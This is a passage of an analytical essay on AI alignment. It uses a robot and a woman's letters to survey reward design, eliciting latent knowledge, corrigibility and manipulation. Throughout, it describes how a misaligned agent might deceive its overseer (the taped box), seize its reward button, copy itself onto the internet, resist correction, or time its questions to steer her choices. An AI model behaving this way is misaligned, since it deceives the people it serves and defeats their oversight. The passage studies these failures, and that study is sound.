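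### Why no sensor detects what she wants

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, supports the fourth premise by explaining why seeing the woman's face and hearing her voice can't be enough for the robot. People's wishes concern things in their own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. People also care how these things really are, whatever they believe about them. For example, the woman wants her letters to be safe, which is different from wanting to think that they are.

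Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person ranks these worlds as high as the others unless the pictures show the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

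A person may also care about something that doesn't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Suppose the woman keeps the letters because she believes her late husband would be hurt if she threw them out. If the robot adopts her model of the world, it will also adopt her mistakes and plan badly. If it uses its own model, which contains no husband who could be hurt, her wish no longer refers to anything. In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI.

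The programmers' code must pick out an entry in the robot's world model, and that entry must correspond to something in the human's world model.

### Whether the code could look the concept up

The second premise would fail if learned concepts always ended up in the same place. Human brains offer some evidence that they don't, because genes also have to shape motivation before the brain has learned anything. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, infers that genes can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, family, or cheating on a partner, because those concepts don't form at predictable locations. The senses have predictable wiring, so genes could attach a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the retina.

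A reward circuit might be able to find the concept of a person by its location if that concept always formed in the same position relative to the areas that detect edges and shapes. Turner's counterexample is people who are blind from birth, whose brains divide up their work quite differently. A circuit that checked the usual location would miss the concept in them, and they would lose whatever concern for others it produced. But they do care about people, so either no such circuit exists or it isn't what makes people care. Turner first put the chance that evolution found some fancier workaround below 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

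*The heritability of human values* criticises this argument on the grounds that values are partly inherited. But genes can change the strength of an innate reward, or how fast a brain region learns, without referring to any learned concept. One reply estimates that the hard-coded reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while a list of everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

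The case of blind people counts only against circuits that read from a fixed location. Genes might instead identify a concept by how it responds. They could in principle encode a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has formed, connect to whichever cells respond to them most strongly. I doubt that evolution did much of this, but programmers can do it deliberately. They collect examples of situations in which the human did or didn't get what she wanted, and use them to train a readout, a small predictor of whether a given concept is active in the world model. The programmers choose which wire carries the readout's output, so the reward module can use it. The argument allows this kind of stand-in for the concept, but it is unclear what the readout will output in situations unlike the examples.

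### What she wants and what looks as if she wants it

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this question in *Eliciting latent knowledge* by imagining an AI that controls a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The AI considers sequences of actions too complicated for the owner to follow and predicts what the camera will show after each, and the owner approves the futures in which the footage looks good. In some of these futures, a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI's predictor must represent this somehow, or it couldn't predict the footage so well. So the designers add a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and they train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

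Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" looks up the diamond's location in the predictor's model and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. They give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, which covers every training case.

The woman's robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose she labels two thousand situations in her house as what she wanted or not, and can check every one of them. Two readouts match all her labels, one that tracks whether she has what she wants and another that tracks whether it looks to her as if she does. Now suppose the robot considers emptying the box, taping it shut and putting it back on the shelf. The first readout gives this plan a low score, but the second gives it a high one because she will see the box and be content. If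 the reward module relies on the second readout, the value function will learn to favour such plans, and a robot that understands her better will be better at carrying them out.

Mistakes in the labels make this more likely. If she mislabels twenty of the two thousand situations because she overlooked something, the readout for appearances still matches every label, while the accurate one misses twenty, so training favours the readout for appearances.

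In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of both points. If the people giving feedback make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under that feedback reports what those people would believe. If they make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that judges agents only by their performance can still produce the simulator. It might also produce an honest agent, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely either outcome is. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the agent. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its trainers divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it would be for a brain-like robot. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the vault report, considers translating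 between the AI's model of the world and a human's to be the core difficulty.

Christiano and colleagues do try looking inside. The simulator has to include a description of how a person thinks, while the translator needs only a dictionary between two models, so a penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator. This may work when the predictor's model is small. But the dictionary can grow with the model while the description of the person stays the same size, so beyond some point the simulator may be the simpler of the two. A brain-like robot's world model keeps growing, so it could pass that point. A penalty on computing time seemed more promising to them, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But this also fails if the human reasoning that the simulator must copy is easy enough to compute in the training cases. They deliberately looked for worst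 cases, and nobody knows whether ordinary training would tend to find the translator or the simulator.

### The words, the smile and the old concept

A readout can also attach to the wrong entry. If the labels come from recordings in which somebody says "this is what she wants", the entry most active at those moments may be the one for the words themselves. The robot would then be rewarded for hearing them, and could get that reward by playing a recording while it carries the letters to the bin.

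Or the readout might attach to her smile. She smiles when she gets what she wants, and nobody was trying to produce smiles for their own sake during training, so the two coincided. Once smiles bring reward, the robot looks for the easiest way to get them, and the taped box is enough. Reading the letters might make her cry, so the robot would steer her away from them, even on an evening when she wants to read them more than anything else.

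Finally, the readout may attach to the right entry but lose it later, when the world model reorganises. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic or even clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means. AI safety researchers call this kind of change in basic concepts an ontology shift. A goal defined by raw inputs would survive the shift because the inputs stay the same, but de Blanc rejects this approach because people want the agent to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for that.

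De Blanc's own method looks for the translation between the old model and the new one that lets each reproduce the other's predictions most closely. In the example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then discovers that the corridor has five. The translation matches the new ends to the old ones and the new second and fourth places to the old second and third. It splits the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The agent goes to the right-hand end, as expected.

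That goal was an easy one because the agent can see when it is at an end. Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places. The same translation gives the new fourth place a value of 1 and the new third place about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. The old goal could have meant "third from the left" or "second from the right", which were the same place until the corridor grew. The method picks one of these meanings, although the original goal gives no reason to prefer it. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

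The robot could have the same problem with the letters. In its first month it may have a single entry for things she doesn't want touched, learned from the times she told it off, and the readout attaches to that entry. A year later it distinguishes things she treasures, things she is keeping for her sister and things she is afraid to open. The old entry may now record little more than being told off, and she has never told the robot off about the letters. Its understanding of why she keeps them is in new entries that the readout was never trained on. New labels would help if they kept up with the changes.

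### Whether "her preferences" is one thing

The difficulty described so far is in hitting the target, which assumes that there is one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as basic facts about a person. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences can be incomplete and can change with time and setting. Learning a single reward function from someone's choices ignores this, which they think is acceptable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

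Suppose someone asks the woman about the letters on a busy day when she needs the shelf, and she says to throw them out. On her husband's birthday, she says to keep them. In front of her sister, she says she would never part with them. She may be sincere every time. A good world model might then have separate entries for what she would say now, what she would choose next week, and what she would stand by after reading all the letters, but no single entry for what she wants. The entry the readout attaches to would depend on when someone collected the labels.

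Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant by standards that the people affected have negotiated. A good assistant would notice that she is undecided and wouldn't treat Tuesday's answer as final. This seems to me a better aim for the robot, and it wouldn't have to change every time she did. But a reward module could refer to it no more easily, because "good assistant" is also a learned concept that no sensor detects, and it is probably further removed from sensory input than her smile is.

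Her preferences do overlap. Throwing out the letters without asking her would probably go against all of them. A pointer to "ask before doing anything she can't undo" would avoid much of the trouble of deciding which preference is the real one, although the robot would still need a concept of what she can't undo.

### Concepts that any learner would find

Wentworth hopes that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that any capable learner will arrive at roughly the same ones. This is known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. One piece of evidence for it is that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it could mean. Another is that separately trained neural networks seem to converge on similar internal representations.

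Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. Let the woman and the robot make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a hidden variable, written Λ, that accounts for everything the two observations have in common. In other words, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once Λ is known. Her variable is certain to be a function of the robot's, whichever one the robot uses, if and only if she could also work out her variable from either observation alone:

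$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

If each observation alone reveals her variable, that variable is part of what the observations have in common, and the robot's variable has to account for it. Conversely, the robot might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its variable, so her variable has to follow from each of them. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, and once it is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

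Her feelings about the letters don't fit nearly as well. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that she leaves the box alone on 80% of days if she treasures the letters and on 40% if she doesn't, and that both are equally likely at first. The robot starts with one bit of uncertainty, and after seeing one day's behaviour it still has 0.88 of a bit on average. It could learn from either of two long stretches of days whether she usually leaves the box alone, so every good model has to contain that fact in some form. But if habit could explain her behaviour as well as love does, the models needn't contain her reason.

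Such concepts don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural abstractions for having too few worked examples and tying the mathematics to them too loosely. Wentworth has suggested that an agent's willingness to accept correction might be a natural concept, in which case programmers could aim for it without defining everything else people care about. That would suit the woman well, but nobody has shown that willingness to accept correction is a natural concept.

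### Making the world model readable

Another hope is to give the agent a world model that people can read. *Research Agenda*, a plan for building world models with no agent attached, calls for one in a symbolic language with an orderly hierarchy. Understanding it would be like learning a huge codebase and some new physics, which is hard but is something people know how to do. *Research Agenda* acknowledges that a world model powerful enough to be useful would be hard to make safe. Other researchers propose fixing the model's basic form in advance, for example as objects in three-dimensional space, so that ordinary code could refer to them. A robot built this way could easily find the box, but it might not count a mind running on a computer as a person unless somebody had written that in.

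Byrnes sees this as one possible route to a proof. Researchers would precisely define the things people care about, translate the agent's understanding into those definitions, and then prove theorems about what the agent is trying to do. He is sceptical because much of what matters, such as honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell, or daytime, is hard to describe as objects in space. Wentworth answered that natural concepts needn't be localised objects. Daytime is what light readings at many places in the same area have in common. He also expects any concepts an AI has and people lack to be unfamiliar but easy enough to grasp on seeing them, as snow is for someone who grew up in a desert.

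Wentworth's answer works well for daytime, but I find it less convincing for honesty, and the woman's wishes about her letters are harder still. Even if we could prove that the robot has the right concept, we wouldn't know which of the ten million nodes holds it. Byrnes expects finding the node to be a huge research project at best, and the robot would keep learning in the meantime. He guesses that a person consults and revises their world model about five times a second. If people had to inspect every revision, the robot would run many orders of magnitude slower than a competitor's robot. If a program did the inspecting, its programmers would first have to tell it how to recognise the woman's wishes.

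## Ways to wire the reward module to a person's preferences

Programmers who can't write "if she wants this, give reward" need a substitute for that rule, and they can put it in different parts of the agent. They can base reward on signals the woman gives or on the output of a readout. They can also leave the reward module unchanged and either edit the value function or write a planner that looks up her wishes in the world model. The choice affects what the robot tries to do with her letters and whether it has a reason to ask her first.

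### A button on the wall

The reward module can read a button as easily as it reads a sugar sensor. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes (2025) works out what a brain-like agent would want if its reward came from a physical button on a wall. He compares the button to an addictive drug. People become addicted by taking a drug, not by hearing that it exists, so the programmers have to press the button a few times before the agent cares about it. They should also:

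- let the agent learn about the world beforehand, for example from videos;
- switch off other rewards, such as one for curiosity, or make them much weaker;
- let the agent watch the button, so that it sees a press just before each reward;
- press the button whenever they have promised to.

The agent then comes to want people to press the button, and this shouldn't take many presses. Similarly, after one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can book a table and work out which bus to take.

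From then on, people can offer the agent a button press in exchange for work. Byrnes imagines giving it $100,000 and promising to press the button if it makes a billion. He would withdraw the money and wait a year before pressing, while lawyers and accountants looked for anything illegal or underhand. This could be very profitable until the agent learned to cheat. In *My AGI safety research*, he says this is partly why he doubts that companies will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important alignment research.

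Suppose the woman promises to press the button if the robot makes room in the cupboard without getting rid of anything she wanted. The robot thinks there is an 84% chance that she would be glad to lose the box of letters. If it throws the box out, it gets a press 84% of the time. If it asks first, she says yes and presses 84% of the time, and otherwise the box stays and she doesn't press. Asking gains the robot nothing, because she doesn't press whether she is heartbroken over losing the letters or merely still has a full cupboard.

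The robot could also use the taped-box trick, with clutter from the shelf in place of the letters. She would then press unless she opened the box first. If she has a 5% chance of opening it, the trick earns a press 95% of the time, so the robot prefers it to being honest. If she waits a year and her chance of opening it rises to 20%, the trick earns a press only 80% of the time, and the robot does better by being honest. A delay therefore protects her only against tricks that the robot thinks she is likely enough to discover.

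The robot is uncertain only about when she will press. It tolerates the off switch as long as resisting would lose it more presses than it would gain, and once it can seize the button it no longer needs her goodwill. Byrnes finds it hard to say what an agent would do at that point. It might force people to press, drug them until they wanted to, or build a machine to press for it, and it would probably want to get rid of anyone who could interfere. One reader objected that drug users often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever agent might end up wanting something else. Byrnes replied that people have other drives that compete with the drug, and that the programmers would have switched those drives off in the agent.

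Byrnes also discusses an older scheme from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which people reward an AI with secret number sequences that it can't forge. The first sequence would give it 99% of its maximum possible utility, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. Bostrom says the AI will always cooperate if rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next sequence and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk. This holds by a narrow margin, because cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01% of the maximum, while rebelling is worth at most 98% if losing one sequence means losing them all. The AI must also trust people to hand over the sequences more than 99% of the time, a condition Bostrom himself doubted would be met. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a utility function of this kind, and thinks the number sequences are only marginally better than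 a button.

People could instead hide the button by pausing the agent after it sends an email, scoring the email, and restarting the agent with the reward already delivered. The agent would not see anyone press the button, and would come to enjoy sending good emails, as a hungry person enjoys swallowing food. Someone could reward the robot this way each time it asked about an old box, so that it came to like asking. But the scores would still depend on what the scorer notices, and Byrnes expects such an agent to want to copy itself onto the internet and gather power there.

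The reward button might only have to work until the agent produces a better plan. Byrnes considers promising the agent a button press for a convincing solution to the alignment problem, perhaps with a second copy of the agent rewarded for finding faults in it. He thinks this would fail because experts already disagree about which plans are sound, so a convincing plan may not be a good one, and because both copies would gain by working together to seize control of the buttons.

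### Rewarding the robot's own understanding

A button rewards the robot for results that the woman can see. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, and argues that such rewards lead an agent to scheme, because it learns that it can get reward by breaking rules unnoticed. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a safe reward must also depend on what the agent is thinking. He doesn't think this is enough, because a curiosity reward also depends on the agent's thoughts and makes the problem worse.

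A readout could provide such a reward. Byrnes has sketched a method that he calls lousy but not hopeless. The agent watches many videos, and people mark, second by second, when somebody is getting what they want. These labels train the readout. Once the agent starts working, it receives reward in proportion to how strongly each of its thoughts activates the readout. The programmers write the training rule and the formula that turns the readout's output into reward.

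If the readout has found the right concept, the taped box no longer tempts the robot. The thought of the woman without her letters scores badly even if she never finds out, because the robot knows they are gone. If the readout has attached to her smile or to what she believes, the trick scores well, as it did with the button. Byrnes suspects that the wrong concept is often easier to learn. He argues that an agent would learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because somebody gets annoyed right after the agent is caught. Stopping the training early wouldn't help then, because the agent would have learned the wrong lesson first.

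The robot's uncertainty about her is still in its world model, but the readout may not pass it on accurately. Suppose the readout gives "throw the box out" a score of 0.84. If the score is the probability that she would get what she wants, then "ask her and do as she says" should score close to 1, and the robot asks. But the score may instead measure how closely the thought resembles the labelled scenes. Asking then scores higher only if enough of the people in the videos asked before they threw things out.

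Byrnes would use several readouts, for example for honesty, obedience and the task itself. Adding their outputs would be a mistake, because a very high score on one could make up for a terrible score on another. Suppose taping the box scores 0.9 for her apparent satisfaction, 0.1 for honesty and 1.5 for tidiness, while asking her scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. If the robot adds the scores, it gets 2.5 for taping and 2.3 for asking, so it tapes the box. If the programmers require at least 0.5 on every readout, it asks her. Byrnes favours such thresholds, or a formula that gives less credit for each further gain, but doesn't know what the details should be.

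### Editing the value function

In 2023 Byrnes published a plan, which he called mediocre, that installs the desire directly. He illustrates it with someone whose greatest hero announces that the moon is the most wonderful thing there is. If the remark makes a deep enough impression, the fan starts to find anything that involves the moon more attractive, from posters to space travel, and is horrified by the idea of a villain blowing it up. In Byrnes's rough model, the valence of a complex thought is a weighted average of the valences of its parts, so raising the valence of "moon" affects every thought that contains it.

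Byrnes would do the same to an agent by hand:

1. Train the agent until it has the right concept, and stop before it can undermine its programmers.
2. Find the activity in its world model that corresponds to the concept, for example by recording what becomes active when people in videos use the words, and check the result by studying what else activates it.
3. Give that concept a very high valence, and perhaps set every other valence to zero.
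4. Let the agent continue to learn and act.

Byrnes's example of a concept is "human flourishing". The woman's robot would need something like "this woman gets what she wants". He thinks the method needs a single familiar concept with recognisable examples. This rules out more elaborate targets, such as what she would want after unlimited reflection, because nobody knows what a good example of that looks like.

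Byrnes thinks the robot would not persuade itself that she had what she wanted, because it would judge the plan to deceive itself by its present values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon and wants to save it from a villain would not tape a paper disc to the ceiling and decide that the disc was the moon. But people do accept some substitutes, as when bodybuilders inject oil to make their arms look muscular. The robot is least likely to accept a substitute if its concept of her wishes is already clearly different from its concept of her looking pleased.

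If every other valence is zero, the robot has to work out each time why it should charge its battery. Real agents need habits, so Byrnes would let useful actions gain some value from what they lead to. The robot might then come to like tidying for its own sake and prefer it to her happiness. In 2025 he described a patch that would keep the installed desire from fading and stop any other desire from becoming as strong.

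Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan. In *My AGI safety research* he writes that it conflicts with continuous learning and with an agent's constant exposure to new situations. He is also uneasy that the agent's motivation would be unlike that of any human or animal, so there is little experience to learn from.

### Reading out a whole belief

The most ambitious design would build an assistance game inside the brain-like agent. The programmers would write a planner that keeps an explicit probability distribution over what the woman might want. The planner would update this distribution by using the learned world model to estimate how likely her actions would be under each possible wish, so the robot's knowledge of her would replace the Boltzmann formula. It would then choose the action with the highest expected value to her.

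This design has the advantage that the programmers could inspect the belief and adjust it. For instance, they could make sure it always includes the small probability of catastrophe, which restored deference in the earlier calculation. In the other designs, the robot's uncertainty is spread through a learned model that nobody can read.

But the planner would need much more from the world model than one concept. It would have to find the part that represents the woman, set a wish in it and predict what she would do. The world model learned to predict her as she is and may not represent her wishes separately. By Armstrong and Mindermann's result, a model that predicts her perfectly is compatible with any wish, so good predictions would not show that the planner was querying the model correctly.

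| Design | What the programmers write | Where the uncertainty sits | Whether the robot defers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Code that reads one wire | In its predictions of when she will press | Only while cheating would lose it presses | It tricks her or takes the button |
| Trained readout | A training rule and a formula for reward | In the world model, blurred by the readout | If the readout's output behaves like a probability | The readout tracks appearances or goes out of date |
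| Edited value function | An edit that gives one concept a high valence | In the world model | While asking her is the best way to find out | The concept changes, or the doubt runs out |
| Assistance planner | The planner, the possible wishes and the questions to the world model | In an explicit belief over her wishes | Under the conditions of the off-switch proofs | The world model gives wrong answers, or the doubt runs out |

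### A fixed desire with an uncertain object

The edited value function can still give the robot a reason to learn about the human, as in an assistance game, even though it contains no θ or probabilities. The robot's desire is fixed, and Russell's principles were meant to avoid fixed goals, but the effect depends on what the desire is for. A robot that wants her to get what she wants, whatever that is, can't choose a plan until it knows more about her. It would have nothing left to find out if it instead wanted the box gone because she once wanted that.

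If the valence of each outcome is proportional to its worth to her, and the robot starts with the same belief about the letters as in the off-switch game, its scores for throwing the box out, leaving it alone and asking her match the values in the game. It then asks her for the same reason. The proof relied on averaging over a belief, which works the same way whether programmers wrote the belief down or the agent learned it. So a pointer to one concept could reproduce the assistance game's deference, with the world model supplying both the prior and the human model.

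This depends on how the agent scores an uncertain plan. In Byrnes's rough model, the weights in the average depend on which parts of the thought the agent is attending to, so they need not match the probabilities. In the letters example, she would be worse off 16% of the time, by 0.525 on average, so the gain from asking is 0.083. If the robot gives the unhappy outcome only 5% of its attention, the gain falls to about 0.026, and a question that annoyed her by 0.05 would no longer seem worthwhile. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome expects her to be pleased either way, so it expects no gain from asking. It behaves like the simulated robot of Benavoli and colleagues that kept a single best estimate and never deferred.

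Because the reason for asking is the same, it also disappears once the robot is nearly sure what she wants. The programmers' edit is still in effect, so the robot wants what it wanted at first, but it now believes it knows how to provide it. A brain-like robot might reach this point sooner than the robot in the game, because it learns from everything that happens in the house and not only from her answers. It could also read the letters to find out how much they matter to her.

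### Whether programmers can dictate this kind of reasoning

Shah thinks assistance games are a very good framework, but he has explained why he mostly doesn't work on them. If people build advanced AI out of explicit planning or search algorithms, they can write the assistance game into the planner. If they scale up deep learning instead, training searches for a program that does well, and that program is the intelligent part. Training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs would behave equally well on those inputs, but only some would keep track of what people might want, and the designers can't choose between them by writing code.

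Programmers write a brain-like agent's planning loop and learning rules, but the agent learns its world model, value function and habits of thought. Byrnes expects its beliefs and desires to be separate learned structures, each hard to read. That separation would give the programmers a place to intervene. He contrasts this with Wentworth's expectation of a single learned structure that holds both, in which case the programmers would first have to find the agent's goals within it.

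If Byrnes is right about this, the programmers may not need to specify how the robot reasons. Finding out what one doesn't know is useful for almost any goal. A robot that wanted to bake the woman's favourite cake would ask for the recipe, and training for general competence ought to teach it to do so. That training won't make the robot want to bake the cake, but the programmers have some access to its desires. So the brain-like agent is closer to Shah's hopeful case than a program found by deep learning is, provided the programmers can find the right concept. But competence teaches the robot to ask only while asking is useful to it, so after that the woman will keep the final say only if the robot wants her to have it.

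### The first-person problem

Programmers might want to install "I let her decide" alongside "she gets what she wants". In the earlier example, a robot that was nearly sure about the letters obeyed her refusal only if she minded being overruled about as much as it thought she would enjoy the result. Programmers who edit the value function could instead choose how much weight to give letting her decide, and make it as large as they liked.

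The concept is hard to find. Designers can collect videos in which a son goes through his mother's cupboard and asks before he throws anything out. A readout trained on these will detect people asking each other, which is different from "I am asking her". Byrnes calls this gap the first-person problem. A robot that valued the general concept might value watching the neighbours consult each other just as much. It might also act once without asking the woman it is helping if this led to more consultation elsewhere.

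Labelling the robot's own actions would give the right kind of example, but the robot would have to act before anyone had made it safe. People also label only what they see, so the labels can't separate "I was honest" from "nobody caught me". This is partly why Byrnes chose "human flourishing" over "I am being helpful" for his 2023 plan. To find the activity that goes with sincere helpfulness, the programmers would have to observe the agent being helpful and know that it wasn't pretending.

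Another idea is to show the robot labelled videos of itself, much as people learn about themselves partly from how their friends describe them. This might teach the robot which figure in the videos it is, but the labels would still describe only how it looked from outside. Byrnes wrote a long series of essays partly to solve the first-person problem and ended up with a vague idea that he has little hope for.

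He concludes that first-person preferences are safer, though he has questioned whether the problem matters, since people could perhaps do with caring more about results and less about their own part in them. He wants early agents to treat "something bad happened and I caused it" as much worse than "something bad happened", because such an agent would do nothing when in doubt. The distinction also matters for the letters. "She gets what she wants" is a preference about results, which the robot can learn from watching other people. Deference that would last once the robot is no longer uncertain is a preference about its own conduct, which is much harder to teach.

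### When the concept no longer fits

If someone then gave the robot a scanner, it could copy every letter perfectly and throw away the paper. She would keep every word and free up a shelf, but lose the pages her husband wrote on. None of the labelled videos showed anything like this, and the robot's concept of getting what one wants matches only some features of the plan.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this difficulty. To decide whether a strange new arrangement counts as flourishing, or as being helpful, a person imagines it and notices whether it seems good. The words seem to extend easily to new cases because the person is consulting all their own moral feelings, whereas the robot has only a set of associations. "What she wants" has an advantage over "human flourishing" here, because the robot can keep learning about her and can ask. But she may never have thought about scanning the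 letters, in which case she has no existing wish for the robot to discover.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a dilemma about whether programmers should keep training the readout after the robot starts work. If they keep training it, the robot eventually finds situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant, such as the taped box, and learns to like them. If they freeze it, the readout loses its concept as the world model reorganises. Byrnes leans towards continued training, because people's desires also change throughout their lives. He hopes that the agent would use foresight to protect what it cares about, as people do when they refuse to try cigarettes for fear of liking them. But an agent with the wrong desires could protect them in the same way, for example by avoiding situations in which people would correct it.

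A program could also monitor the agent for signs that its concepts are breaking down. Byrnes is fairly hopeful that a simple program could detect such cases, but less hopeful about what should happen next. He considers three responses.

The program could make the agent refuse by forcing the valence of the doubtful thought to be negative. The letters would stay in the box, which is a good result. But if the program is too cautious, the agent does nothing, and its programmers will reduce the caution until the agent is useful. Nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough.

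It could halt the agent and ask the programmers to examine the agent's activity and decide whether the thought was good. Byrnes doubts that they could keep up. He estimates that the agent revises its world model five times a second, so a robot that works sixteen hours a day would make 288,000 revisions. If one in ten thousand were doubtful, the programmers would have to interpret about 29 a day for a single household, each a mass of unlabelled activity.

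Alternatively, the agent could want to ask. It would then use all its intelligence to notice doubtful cases and describe them in words the woman understood, and it could learn how often she likes to be asked. A considerate person behaves this way, and it's the only one of the three options that could cope with the scanner. But the wish to ask is itself a learned concept, and the agent will have to apply it in strange cases. The woman might be drunk or confused when the agent asks, or the agent might ask a leading question. This is also the only option without an independent safeguard, so if the agent's idea of asking is slightly wrong, nothing else prevents the error from spreading.

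### Whether small errors correct themselves

Christiano argued in 2017 that such errors would tend to shrink if the agent is corrigible, meaning that it wants to help people understand and correct it. If its idea of helpfulness is slightly wrong, it will want to know, and it will try to change itself in the way people would like. He described this as a "broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". Designers would only need to get the agent close enough for it to correct the remaining errors.

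This is plausible for many mistakes. If the robot wrongly thinks she likes to be asked at breakfast, and she snaps at it, it will ask at another time if it wants to help. Byrnes replies that some mistakes damage the process of correction itself. He names three, which concern what it means for a person to want something, how people communicate, and how inclined the agent is to examine its own behaviour. Suppose the robot comes to believe that what people say when upset doesn't express what they want. When she protests that she never wanted the letters scanned, it concludes only that she is upset, and so doesn't recognise the correction even though it still wants to be corrected. An agent that has become less inclined to check itself is also less likely to notice that change.

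Neither of them has shown how large the basin is, and it could be large in most directions and absent in these three. Byrnes also doubts the opposite view, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that any powerful agent must care only about results and will therefore resist correction. He thinks an agent could stably care about both results and its own conduct. But he has become less hopeful about corrigibility as a target. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he calls the basin idea wishful thinking and doesn't see how it applies to a brain-like agent. An agent that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. An agent that took pride in being helpful, in the usual sense, would still flatter people, because most people don't think it kind to keep pressing a point.

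He now prefers an agent that wants to find out what is true and explain it to people. He would base its motivation on human social instincts, which might be another way around the pointing problem, but he still expects the plan to fail. The difference in the letters example is that this robot would tell the woman about the damp in the box even if she didn't want to hear it.

### A robot that can predict her answer

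A robot could ask her every time and still decide the result. Suppose it has learned that she says "throw them out" nine times in ten on busy mornings and "keep them" nine times in ten on her husband's birthday. It can then usually get either answer by choosing when to ask. If it also wants an emptier cupboard, it will tend to ask on busy mornings.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that this is a general difficulty. People distinguish advice from manipulation partly by asking whether a decision came from the person's own free will or from somebody else's. On his account, this intuition treats a person's will as uncaused. The better an agent can model someone, the less sense this makes, because it can see how her mood, her surroundings and its own words produce her decision. So as the robot learned more about her,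 its concept of "her own choice" might weaken. The off-switch proofs have a similar gap, because they assume U is fixed before the robot speaks, while here the robot's timing affects what she says she wants.

Byrnes considers several ways to define manipulation more precisely. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has suggested penalising an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms presents this as a stopgap, because it discourages good influences as well as bad ones. Byrnes objects that even true information can change what someone wants, so the robot would have a reason to keep quiet about the damp. He later allowed that this objection might overstate the problem. The programmers could instead build a robot that doesn't care what she concludes, but Byrnes doubts that it could explain anything difficult to her, since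 a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. A third standard is what she would conclude with unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he knows of no reward function that would make a brain-like agent care about it.

Wentworth gave Byrnes a reason to think that a better definition of corrigibility exists. A general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones. If the process working on one part could take over the others to get its own part done, the whole would never finish anything complicated. So any capable mind must already have some way to keep its parts from interfering with each other's goals, and that might be a natural form of corrigibility. Byrnes replied that the human mind doesn't divide up so neatly. Someone drying a sweater for a party keeps the party in mind, so the wish to look nice stops them from shrinking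 it. He concluded only that an AI agent should keep the person's wishes in mind in the same way and feel bad when it goes against them. Wentworth pointed out that people often lose track of their larger purpose.

Even if Wentworth is right, the parts of one mind that share a purpose may be a poor model for a robot and a woman who don't yet share one. The programmers could write a cruder rule, such as a fixed date for every question about her belongings. The robot then couldn't pick which morning to ask her, but it could still decide how to word the question.

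## Experiments with assistants that learn a model of the person

No brain-like agent exists to test these designs on, but researchers have trained assistants to help a simulated or real person whose goal the assistants cannot see. In the largest of these experiments, the assistant plans with a model of the person that it learned from data.

### A house that only one player can see

Laidlaw and colleagues created an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person and the assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. They work on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. At every step, each player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. This gives each player more than 20,000 possible actions, though the rules forbid most of them at any given moment.

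The reward parameter θ is the blueprint. An action that brings the building one step closer to the blueprint gives both players a reward of 1, and one that takes it a step further away gives them −1. Participants in an earlier study built the houses, and the researchers kept some of them back for testing. Earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. The 10<sup>400</sup> goals here are manageable because real houses have walls, roofs and foundations in predictable places. The assistant can also help without knowing much about the goal. For example, if the person marks out a foundation, the assistant can dig it without knowing what will stand on top.

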